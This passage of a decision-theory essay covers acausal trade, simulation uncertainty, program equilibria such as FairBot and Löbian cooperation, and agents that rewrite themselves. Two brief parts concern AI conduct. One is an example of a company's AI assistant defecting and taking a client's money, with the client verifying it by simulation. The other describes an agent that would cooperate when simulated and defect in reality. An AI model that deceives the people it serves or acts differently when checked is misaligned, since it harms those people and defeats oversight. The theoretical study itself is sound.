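Suppose the original is sure to see a clue that a simulation sees with probability e. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the clue changes p, the agent's probability of being the simulation, from one half to e/(1 + e). Even a fairly weak clue can bring p below one quarter, since e only has to be below one third. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would still take one box unless e was below one in a thousand.

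Continuing to exist might be such a clue. A simulation uses computing resources, and the partner may stop it once it has seen the agent begin to make spheres. The original could therefore start making spheres, wait until any simulation the partner had the resources to run would have ended, and then go back to triangles. This is much like the hitchhiker who waits until he is in town, except that the agent is waiting for proof that it is the original rather than for a benefit.

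A partner that foresees the trick has reason not to rely on such a simulation, because it would be making triangles in exchange for spheres that are never made. The partner does better to show the simulation whatever the original will see. The clue then appears in both places, so the agent can't use it to tell whether it is the simulation.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows how this can work. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box B, and fills the real box only if the simulation takes that box alone. An agent that sees a million dollars then can't be sure the money is real. If it expects to take one box, it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and one-boxing is better by $499,500, as when the box is opaque. If it expects to take both, the real box will be empty, so an agent looking at a full one must be the simulation. Taking only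 B would then cause the predictor to fill the real box, so expecting to take both boxes gives the agent a reason to take only B. A causal agent with these beliefs therefore takes one box.

Taylor notes that her framework also covers counterfactual mugging, if the predictor simulates the agent. An agent who hears that the coin landed tails may then be a simulation that the predictor is running because the coin actually landed heads. The agent is equally likely to be real or simulated, so a causal agent values paying at $4,950, the same amount that a policy of paying was worth before the toss.

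In the trade, the triangle-lover might simulate its partner and watch it make triangles. Even then, it may not be safe for a causal agent to defect, because the partner could be showing the same scene to a simulated triangle-lover to find out what it does when it is sure it will get its triangles. Two agents may not be able to simulate each other simulating each other, but the agent can't tell which universe it is in just from what it sees.

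If the partner can't reproduce a clue, the agent might bind itself to cooperate before the clue arrives. Whether this helps depends on what the partner looks at. If the partner looks only at what the simulation finally does, and the simulation never sees the clue, the simulation will cooperate without being bound. Binding then gains the agent nothing if it is the simulation and loses it 1 if it is the original, so a causal agent declines. But if the partner makes triangles only when it sees the simulation bind itself to cooperate even on learning that it is the original, binding is worth 4p − 1, so the agent binds itself if p is still above one quarter when it makes the promise. A partner that wants spheres has good reason to require this promise.

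### Rewriting oneself under the same doubt

The same calculation applies when an agent decides whether to rewrite itself. If its partner's simulation includes the moment of rewriting, and the partner responds to the kind of agent that results, then the agent making the decision may be the simulated one, in universe B. Becoming a cooperator is again worth 4p − 1. Son-of-CDT could then keep bargains with some partners in other universes, because it might have been created inside a partner's simulation.

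An agent that expects to stay unsure whether it is the simulation doesn't need to rewrite itself to cooperate, because it will cooperate anyway. It has a reason to rewrite itself only if it expects p to fall below one quarter later. If it knows that the partner's simulation starts after the rewrite, with the new agent already in place, then it must be the original while it is deciding, and it would lose 1 by rewriting itself and gain nothing.

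The doubt also changes what happens in Retro Blackmail, where a researcher uses an agent's original code to predict whether it will bind itself to refuse her demand. Suppose she does this by running the code. An agent that expects to leave itself alone, and therefore to be blackmailed, compares two possibilities. If it is her simulation, binding itself stops her releasing the virus and saves the original $100 million. If it is the original, binding itself turns a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. Binding is better if

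100p − 50(1 − p) > 0

or p is above one third. At even odds it is worth $25 million. A causal agent can thus protect itself even from somebody who relies on its old code, provided that she has to run the code and that a simulation of the agent would care about the original's money.

### Can this doubt save CDT?

The twin prisoner's dilemma is the hardest case for the idea that a causal agent will cooperate if it is unsure whether it is the simulation. If each twin cares only about its own money, this uncertainty doesn't help. Whichever twin the agent is, it can't causally affect the other's choice, so both twins still defect. The agent could cooperate if it cared about both twins, but then it would have different goals, and a decision theory is supposed to tell agents how to pursue the goals they have.

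Sometimes an agent is certain which of two agents it is. If one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, each knows which twin it is, but their choices may still match almost perfectly. Cooper and colleagues recognise this problem, using an example of twins with shoes of different colours. They solve it by letting an agent assign some probability to being something that doesn't share its observations. This makes the mathematics work, but it is odd to ask an agent that can see its own blue hat to believe that it might be the twin in the red one.

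The story of Dorothea and Theodora has a similar oddity. Theodora thinks like her sister, but nothing in the story says that she is running simulations of her. The paper shows that if Dorothea believed she was probably one of six simulations, causal reasoning would permit her to do what is best for her, but this doesn't show that she has any evidence for the belief. Somebody who accepts the belief because it leads to good results seems to have decided on other grounds which results are good. The paper's standard for the best policy is evidential, as the paper itself says. If a predictor relies on the agent's genes, that standard favours one-boxing, even though no promise the agent makes after its birth could causally influence the predictor.

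Simulations may also not be what makes one-boxing attractive. Gary Drescher suggests imagining practice rounds with toy money. If people played many rounds and found box B full whenever they took it alone and empty whenever they took both, they might well feel that they knew what to do once the money was real, without needing to wonder whether they were inside a computer.

A causal agent can still cooperate when it has real evidence that somebody is simulating it and acting on the result. But a predictor may rely on the agent's genes, on statistics about similar agents, or on a general argument about what triangle-lovers do. If the agent knows that its partner in universe B predicts its behavior in one of these ways, it has no reason to doubt that it is in universe A, where making spheres loses it 1 unit and gains it nothing.

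## Can mutual prediction sustain cooperation?

In the triangle and sphere trade, each agent has to predict a partner that is also trying to predict it. This seemingly could go on forever, since each prediction depends on the other. Game theorists have found several ways for computer programs to avoid this regress. Some of these methods make cooperation the best choice even for players who count only the causal effects of their actions, provided that each program can read the other's code.

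### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before acting on the player's behalf. Tennenholtz takes the idea from John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs such that no player would do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs.

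For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players in the triangle and sphere trade submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits any other program gets at most 0, because the partner's program then defects.

A causal agent can accept this reasoning because the program it submits causes the other program to cooperate or defect. Treutlein shows that players with separable payoffs ignore each other in equilibrium, but that result doesn't apply here because it concerns players who can't influence what the others do. Submitting a program has the same effect as an agent rewriting itself before a predictor examines it.

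This program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a problem Filan (2026) discusses with Oesterheld in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. An extra space in one program would make both defect. So would rewriting one as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", although the rule is the same. Two players who can talk beforehand might agree on a text, but agents in different universes can't communicate.

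Program equilibrium also does not determine how to divide the gains. Tennenholtz proves that an equilibrium can give the players any feasible payoffs, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the trade, that minimum is 0. An equilibrium could therefore have one player always cooperate and the other cooperate only 60% of the time, with payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4 respectively. The second player could even cooperate only one third of the time, which would reduce the first player's payoff to 0. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with a program that always defects.

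### Copying a simulated partner

A less fragile approach is to run the partner's program and do whatever it does. But if both programs work this way, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot, which does the following:

- with a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its partner;
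- otherwise, it runs its partner's program against itself and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, each new simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The chain contains at least n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 simulations if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, the program that ran it copies its move, and so on back to the start. Both real programs therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

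Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds, so a game played only once can have some of the incentives of a repeated one.

To see whether it pays to deviate, suppose that the partner submits ε-grounded FairBot and the agent submits a program that cooperates with probability q. A simulation of that program receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q. The partner then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the agent expects

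3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

If ε is below two thirds, this increases with q, so the agent does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. A program that always defects gets only 3ε.

| ε | Average number of simulations when two FairBots meet | Payoff for always cooperating with FairBot | Payoff for always defecting against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 2 | 0.30 |
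| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.40 |

A defector can gain little when ε is small, but the programs take longer to run. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit of two thirds for a version of the game with every payoff raised by 1.

A causal agent that wondered whether it was its partner's simulation would calculate the same limit. FairBot runs a simulation with probability 1 − ε, and a thirder cooperates with a partner that simulates it more than one third of the time, so ε must be below two thirds. Someone choosing a program in advance and an agent that may be inside a simulation can therefore reach the same decision by different causal arguments.

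Both arguments assume that a program can't tell whether it is running inside a simulation. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, compare the programs to players in a repeated game who never know whether they have reached the last round.

FairBot also cooperates with partners that would have cooperated anyway. In the trade, this means giving up 1 unit for triangles it could have had without giving up anything. Filan objects that an agent shouldn't treat every object in its surroundings as a partner, and Oesterheld agrees that nobody would want to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But he points out that a program that looks like an unconditional cooperator may be part of a test. A player might choose at random from a list of programs in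 which the bottom one cooperates with everyone and each of the others cooperates only with agents that cooperate with the program below it. An agent that meets the bottom program might then be in a simulation run by the next program up, in which case defecting would lose it that program's cooperation.

### When the partner has to infer the program

The partner in universe B never receives the triangle-lover's program and can only infer its contents. The triangle-lover can't change that inference by choosing a different program. A causal agent that is sure it isn't a simulation would therefore decline to install FairBot, even though FairBot would be its best choice if the partner were going to read the program.

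An evidential agent can still treat its choice of program as evidence about what its partner will do. Oesterheld's result is useful to such an agent because it shows that two agents can base their choices on predictions of each other without an endless loop. It doesn't show that the agents' choices are linked across universes.

Inference is also more likely than reading to introduce mistakes, and mistakes accumulate along a chain of simulations. Suppose that two FairBots meet and that each simulation gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If x is the probability that either program cooperates, then

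x = ε + (1 − ε)[0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)]

If ε is 0.01, x is only about 67%, because a typical chain is long enough for something to go wrong. If ε is 0.5, x is about 99%. Agents that have to guess at each other's programs would therefore do better with a large ε and short chains, although a defector would then have more to gain.

### Paying to look

Tennenholtz's programs can read each other without losing any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and must give up some payoff to do so.

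In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let an AI assistant, made by a company called Bobble, manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank.

Bobble then shares some of the code, which allows Alice to spend $7,000 on simulating the assistant before she decides. This doesn't lead her to check every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by not checking. But if she never checked, Bobble would rob her. In the equilibrium where they do business, two conditions hold:

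- Bobble defects 7% of the time, so that trusting it blindly costs Alice an expected 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, the same as a simulation;
- Alice trusts it blindly one time in six, so that defecting earns Bobble an expected $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating.

Alice runs the simulation the other five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. At a price of $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. If the price rises above $20,000, Alice does better to keep her money in the bank. Even when simulation is cheap, there is another equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks away without running the simulation.

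Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar case, as the paper points out, except that the driver always examines the traveller. If she had to pay for the examination, she might sometimes skip it, and a traveller who knew this might sometimes cheat.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. More precisely, suppose that the player who might be simulated could first commit itself to an act in full view of the other, who would then choose its own best response. If both would always do better this way than in any equilibrium of the original game, simulation can help them both. (The theorem also requires that, when the simulator has several equally good responses, the other player doesn't care which it picks.)

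The triangle and sphere trade doesn't meet this condition. If the triangle-lover learns that its partner will make triangles, its best response is to defect and get 3 instead of 2. The partner knows this, so it gains nothing by committing itself, and both get 0. Alice is different because once she knows that the assistant is honest, she wants to hire it. Simulation can help the triangle-lover and its partner only if whoever runs it is willing to reward cooperation even when it would get more by defecting. FairBot does this because its code makes it copy what it sees, whereas the paper assumes that the simulator always does whatever is best for itself at that point.

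Simulation can also make both players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, two people could earn 100 each from a joint business, but the profits would sit in an account protected by a password that one of them chooses. If the other can simulate that choice, he can steal the money, so they never start the business. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. The model assumes that the simulation is perfect and that the other player doesn't supply false code or change the code after sharing it.

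### Proofs instead of simulations

A program can also predict its partner by proving mathematically what the partner will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that do this. One of them cooperates if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two copies of this program cooperate instead of getting stuck, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This is possible because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem implies that it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. It follows from the code that if P is provable, the program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. This argument can be written as a formal proof, so by Löb's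 theorem P is provable, and both copies find the proof and cooperate.

Oesterheld notes that the program as described isn't strictly a program, because no procedure can determine in general whether a statement has a proof. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when the programs search only for proofs up to some fixed length, if that limit is high enough.

The outcome depends heavily on what the programs try to prove. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect, two copies of it will both defect, even though this rule sounds more generous. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, the logic doesn't depend on which act is good for the players, so a program of this type and its copy both take whichever act they try to prove the other will take.

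Relying on proofs has some advantages over simulating a partner and copying its move. A program that cooperates only when it has a proof that its partner will cooperate can't be exploited, as long as its logic is sound. Oesterheld describes a stricter version, based on one by Barasz and colleagues, that also requires a proof that the partner would probably defect against a program that always defects, so it doesn't cooperate with unconditional cooperators. He shows that all these programs cooperate with each other and with FairBot, as long as the stricter version allows for the chance that FairBot cooperates whatever its partner does. Agents who couldn't agree on a method in advance might therefore still cooperate.

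Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, argue that proofs can also be more efficient than mutual simulation. A program can prioritize the statements that would settle the whole loop at once, instead of working through it one simulation at a time. If they are right, civilizations wanting to trade across universes would have reason to write arguments about each other rather than run nested simulations.

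It is less clear that such proofs would be available. The programs in that paper search for proofs by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order, a method chosen for simplicity that nobody would use in practice. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, although one can still run the network. Proving something about a whole civilization would presumably be harder still, unless some general argument covered civilizations of many kinds.

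The more often partners use proofs, the less reason a causal agent has to think that it is a simulation, and the probability it assigns to being one could fall below the one quarter it needs to cooperate. A partner that already had a proof would also have no causal reason to spend resources on a simulation, since running one in universe B can't affect what happens in universe A.

### Rewarding those who reward others

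Considering trade between only two civilizations leaves out the difficulty of dealing with a vast number of them. In a 2026 exchange under Tom Davidson's post *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, a commenter pointed out that civilizations could only sample each other, and thought the temptation to free-ride might cause trade to break down.

The temptation to free-ride depends on how much of the help is conditional. Suppose a civilization gives up 1 unit for every 3 it receives from others, and a share s of what it receives comes from civilizations that have simulated it individually and would stop helping if it stopped. The rest comes from civilizations that rely on statistics, which one civilization's behavior hardly changes. Free-riding saves 1 unit and loses 3s, so a civilization gains by free-riding if s is below one third. The commenter doesn't show that s would be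 that low. An evidential agent might contribute even when s is zero, if its choice were good evidence about the choices of enough other civilizations.

Davidson answered that if civilizations each simulated a million others, each would be simulated a million times, and they could reward only those they saw rewarding others. He thought this would be a stable equilibrium. A million is the right average for any finite number of civilizations, but most of the simulations might be of civilizations that are easy to simulate, while others are rarely simulated at all. Davidson also suggested that people who simulate worlds for entertainment could sell what they learn to traders in their own universe. One reply in the thread is that they might rerun an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result, which would make their worlds a poor guide to what real civilizations do.

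Checking whether a civilization rewards others is also much harder than checking how it treats you. You have to follow its simulations of a million civilizations, each of which may be simulating a million more. Cooper and colleagues show that this is already a problem with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the expected number of simulations is 2(1 − ε) at the first level, 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and so on. The expected total is infinite if ε is one half or less.

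With m partners, the total is finite only if 1 − ε is below 1/m. But 1 − ε must be above one third to deter defection in a trade with these payoffs. With three or more partners, no value of ε meets both conditions.

A program could avoid this by simulating only one of the others at random. But if the simulated civilization refuses to help somebody, the program can't determine whether that civilization is free-riding or punishing a free-rider. Cooper and colleagues have a better solution, in which each program controls the random numbers its simulations receive so that the chains of simulations get shorter at every level. If the players' payoffs are separable, this can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could get while being punished. The programs finish, but with a million partners each, three levels of simulation could involve 10¹⁸ runs.

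Davidson also suggests that a civilization could insert its own universe into the simulations that its simulated partners run, "guaranteeing 2-way trade". This would show the civilization how those partners would treat it if they simulated it, but it wouldn't cause the real partners to include the civilization in their samples.

Davidson leaves open whether civilizations would reach the equilibrium he describes. If no civilization rewards those that reward others, one that starts rewarding others gets nothing in return and ends up worse off, so a multiverse in which all civilizations ignore each other would also be stable.

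## Would the new theory be evidential, updateless or a hybrid?

An agent that abandons CDT might start to count evidence as well as causes, or it might still count only causes but choose a whole policy instead of one act at a time. It could also make both changes.

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two dimensions. The first is whether the theory considers evidential, causal or logical dependence. The second is whether the agent updates on its observations before ranking its options. Let D be the agent's act, R its decision rule and o what it has observed. EDT ranks acts by E(U | D, o), the expected value given the act and the observation, and CDT ranks them by E(U | do(D), o). Their updateless versions rank rules by E(U | R) and E(U | do(R)) respectively. FDT also uses E(U | do(R)), but takes do(R) to change the rule's output wherever anything computes it.

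An evidential agent can learn what it needs to know by recording what similar agents did and what they got. A causal agent instead needs the results of an experiment in which an outsider assigns acts at random, without the predictor foreseeing the assignment. For updateless CDT, the outsider would have to assign whole decision rules.

An agent that rewrites itself also has to consider when it does so, because some predictions may be older than the rewrite. The candidates then behave as follows:

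| | Opaque box | Transparent box, full | Opaque box, scan older than the rewrite | Trade with universe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Takes both | Takes both | Defects |
| EDT | Takes one | Takes both | Takes one | Cooperates |
| CDT applied once to a whole policy (Son-of-CDT) | Takes one | Takes one | Takes both | Defects |
| EDT applied once to a whole policy | Takes one | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |
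| UDT or FDT | Takes one | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |

In the first two columns, the predictor examines the agent after any rewrite. In the last column, the agent is sure it isn't a simulation, it doesn't know what its partner has done, and their choices are linked strongly enough to make the trade worthwhile.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends "policy-based causal decision theory", which is much like the theory in the third row. Barnett thinks that CDT is right about which kind of dependence matters but wrong to ignore predictors and simulations. It looks odd that the policy-based theory doesn't take observations into account, but Barnett considers this a virtue in an agent that has to give others reliable assurances.

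### Why a causal agent wouldn't choose EDT

A causal agent judges a successor by what installing it would cause. By that standard, EDT is only a partial improvement on CDT, even though it takes one box in the standard Newcomb problem.

Suppose the agent expects to face four problems after it rewrites itself: an opaque and a transparent Newcomb problem with predictors who will scan the new agent, an opaque one with a predictor who scanned the old agent, and the smoking lesion. The predictors are right 99% of the time, and p is the probability that the old predictor's box is full. The causal agent values its options like this:

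| | Keep CDT | Install EDT | Install Son-of-CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, new scan | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent box, new scan | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Opaque box, old scan | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Pleasure of smoking | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

EDT is worth $977,000 more than CDT, so the agent would install EDT if those were its only options. But Son-of-CDT is worth $981,010 more than EDT. Most of that gain comes from the transparent box, and the rest comes from taking the old predictor's thousand dollars and from smoking.

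Stuart Armstrong, in a 2017 post from a series also called *Acausal Trade*, describes the result as a "CDT-FDT hybrid". He distinguishes an agent's theory of what depends on what from its decision procedure. A causal agent can replace its decision procedure, but it uses its causal theory of dependence to choose the replacement. Armstrong says that an agent that already accepted FDT's wider notion of dependence, but still made decisions as CDT does, would immediately turn itself into a full FDT agent. It would then take one box from every predictor, including those who had already made their predictions.

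Being able to modify itself therefore gives a causal agent a reason to become updateless, but no reason to consider non-causal dependence. If it comes to treat its choices as evidence about universe B, it must do so for some reason other than expected causal gains.

### EDT would replace itself too

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an evidential agent that hasn't yet looked at the boxes still wants to bind itself to taking only one. If it can rewrite itself before looking, it will, so EDT isn't reflectively stable either. Its successor follows the policy that looked best by evidential standards at the time of the rewrite.

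An evidential agent wants the promise for longer than a causal agent does, so the two can install different successors. Suppose a predictor scans an agent on Sunday and decides on Monday whether to put a million in box B, which is transparent and sits in a locked room. The agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday and enters the room on Wednesday. A causal agent installs a successor that will take both boxes. An evidential agent installs one that will take only box B even when it sees that B is full, because installing it is good evidence that the predictor foresaw this and put the million there. But if the evidential agent sees the full box through a window on Monday night, it no longer has that reason, and it too installs a successor that will take both.

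The order of the changes can therefore matter. A causal agent that could choose only between CDT and EDT would install EDT to get the million in Newcomb's problem. The new agent would then judge further changes by evidential standards, and might turn itself into something that makes spheres for universe B. The original agent would have considered those spheres a waste, but it might accept that small loss to get the million.

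An agent can't avoid this instability just by foreseeing what it will do. Philosophers call an agent "sophisticated" if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them, so that it never makes a plan it will go on to break. But in a discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post by Martín Soto, one participant noted that a sophisticated agent facing counterfactual mugging would still turn itself into an agent that pays, if it could do so before learning how the coin had landed. Another participant cited the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's term for the property that such an agent's decision theory lacks. A theory is "self-recommending" if, by its own standards, it is one of the theories an agent may choose to use.

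Many people who take one box may have been attracted by the idea of commitment rather than by evidential reasoning. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in a class he taught followed EDT. After discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, which EDT advises against.

### Robots that don't know what they want

CDT and EDT give the same answer in both ordinary Newcomb problems when each is applied once to a whole policy. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in cases that may not be coherent, such as the smoking lesion. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski agrees that the original lesion problem is badly posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others, but evidential agents who understood the problem wouldn't smoke,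 whether or not they had the lesion. He therefore looks for a version without this fault.

In his version, a factory has built equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A robot uses its own goals to work out what an act is worth, but it has no beliefs about what those goals are and can't watch itself calculate. It can learn which type it is only from what it does.

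A causal smoke-lover thinks it has an even chance of being on the list. Smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it smokes. An evidential smoke-lover considers what smoking would reveal. If smoke-lovers always smoked and other robots never did, smoking would imply certain destruction, for a total of −90, and abstaining would imply safety, so the robot would abstain. But if no robot ever chose to smoke, smoking would reveal nothing, so the robot would smoke.

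To get a definite outcome, Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random. Evidential smoke-lovers then smoke just often enough that smoking raises a robot's probability of being on the list by 10 percentage points, a risk that offsets the pleasure. A commenter's formula implies that they smoke 1.5 times as often as the robots that smoke only by accident, or about 1.5% of the time if accidents happen 1% of the time. The hunter still destroys them, even though they give up almost all the pleasure of smoking.

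Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help an evidential robot. Demski treats an updateless agent as one that uses CDT or EDT to choose its policy as soon as it is born. A newborn robot doesn't know its type either, and adopting a policy of smoking would be as bad a sign about its type as smoking itself. Updateless EDT therefore abstains, while updateless CDT smokes.

One commenter altered the payoffs to make CDT look bad instead. Smoking now gives a smoke-lover 10 if the hunter is about to destroy it, but −90 if it survives, because it becomes terribly ill. The other robots have no reason to smoke. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so if it smokes, it must be on the list. It therefore smokes and gains 10. A causal smoke-lover still thinks it has an even chance of surviving, so it values smoking at −40 and abstains. The commenter blames the robots' design,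 since they use their goals to value outcomes but treat those goals as unknown when assigning probabilities. Another commenter replied that a causal robot is right to abstain given what it knows.

Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, though he thinks people may be ignorant of their own values in a similar way. The example shows that the two updateless theories differ, but not that they would often disagree for an agent that knew what it wanted.

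### Can introspection remove the evidence?

Demski gave his robots no ability to introspect because introspection is the basis of an old defence of EDT. Suppose your finger tickles whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you notice whether it tickles, your choice tells you nothing more about the box, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that rational agents always have something like this tickle, because they know their own beliefs and desires. In his view, whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational agent's choice must work through those beliefs and desires, so the choice gives the agent no further evidence. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's claim that if agents monitor their own deliberation properly, EDT "will deliver correct prescriptions", by which he meant that it would agree with CDT.

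Brian Skyrms found a gap in this argument. Suppose the agent gradually leans towards whichever act currently looks better by evidential standards. Let δ be the difference between the probability that box B is full given that the agent takes one box and the probability that it is full given that it takes both. One-boxing looks better by

$1,000,000 × δ − $1,000

so the agent leans towards it as long as δ is above one in a thousand. In Skyrms's model, the agent's choice provides less and less evidence as the agent becomes surer what it will do. As it grows more confident that it will take one box, δ falls to one in a thousand. The two acts then look equally good, and the agent stops there, almost decided on one-boxing but never quite certain.

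Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the agent has no good reason to stop deliberating. Since δ is still above zero, the agent may have more to learn about itself. He assumes that δ keeps shrinking as long as the agent deliberates, even when the two acts look equally good. Once δ falls below one in a thousand, the agent starts to favor taking both boxes, and it ends up certain that it will.

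The trade between universes is much more vulnerable to this kind of self-knowledge, because the rise in probability must exceed one third. If introspection reduced the rise from 0.6 to 0.3, the agent would defect, though it would still take one box in Newcomb's problem if δ were 0.3. An agent that has worked out what it is about to do may already know what a partner who reasons like it will do, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the partner. The agent might then reach the safe moment to defect through introspection alone.

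Huttegger accepts that this can fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can discover. Such an agent would have to believe that something besides its beliefs, desires and the decision rule it endorses is influencing its choice. Huttegger says the agent would then lack "integrity" and couldn't expect to be fully effective. David Lewis had objected earlier that a decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational and don't fully know themselves. Huttegger answers that we should compare two theories by what each recommends at its best.

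If the tickle defence succeeds, an evidential agent would also install Son-of-CDT. By the time it chose a successor, it would know itself so well that it would learn nothing new from its choice about a scan already made. A later scan would still depend on which successor it installed. It would therefore rank its options as a causal agent does.

### How much should it forget?

Son-of-CDT uses the standpoint from when the agent rewrote itself. UDT may use an earlier one, from before the agent had observed anything, and its results then depend on how good the agent's judgement was at that point.

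In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent's successors keep its properties. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them. They prove that UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself in a "fair" environment, where payoffs depend only on outward behavior. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it and so has the same payoff.

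An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time and can end up with less than it could have got. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first press before the second. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If UDT 1.0 expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too, and gets $5 instead of $10. It would have reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1, so the proof for UDT 1.0 needs a further assumption that rules out such cases.

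The proof for UDT 1.1 would work equally well for Son-of-CDT, which also ranks whole policies from a single fixed standpoint. An agent therefore can't use stability to decide which standpoint to adopt, and some are very bad. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent with limited computing power starts with almost arbitrary beliefs, because it hasn't yet had time to think. They call such a prior "terrible", and a policy chosen using it would be arbitrary too.

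They use a version of counterfactual mugging to show when new information should matter. The coin has an unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely, and the predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If the real toss lands heads, she asks for $10. If it lands tails, she gives $100 to an agent that she predicts would have paid. Let h be the probability of heads after the practice tosses. If she considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, paying is worth

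$100 × (1 − h) − $10 × h

This is positive if h is below 10/11, so a UDT agent uses what it has seen. But she might set the chance of a reward by averaging over all the practice tosses the agent could have seen. The coin is fair on average, so paying is then worth $50 − $10 × h. This is positive whatever h is, so the agent pays even if it has watched a long run of heads.

An ideal updateless agent would therefore act on new information except where others reward it for how it would have acted on different information. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to make an agent treat the results of its own calculations this way.

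In response to Soto's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it can respond to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self must still decide which information its later acts may depend on. If those acts depend on more information, the agent can respond better to its situation but may be easier for others to exploit. He argued that no rule can strike this balance without relying on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

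The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two players each choose whether to push ahead or yield. A player does best by pushing ahead while the other yields, but both do worst if neither yields. A player who visibly commits to pushing ahead gives the other a reason to yield, so each wants to commit first, before it has thought much about its opponent. If both commit, both get the worst result. Partners in different universes could clash similarly over how to divide the gains from trade.

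One commenter suggested that agents should take account of what they calculate but not what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money in muggings that depend on the answer to a calculation rather than a coin toss, but the commenter thought these would be rare. Soto doubted that other agents would give up the advantage of committing before they calculate.

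Armstrong would have an agent forget much less. He accepts that an agent with time to prepare should make itself into one that pays in counterfactual mugging. But he sees no profit in paying if the agent first thinks about the problem when it hears that the coin landed tails. If the demand for money depended on whether 17 × 19 is 323 instead of on a coin, an agent that was briefly unsure could commit itself to paying whatever the answer is before working it out, but Armstrong thinks it should just do the multiplication.

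### Partners who might have existed

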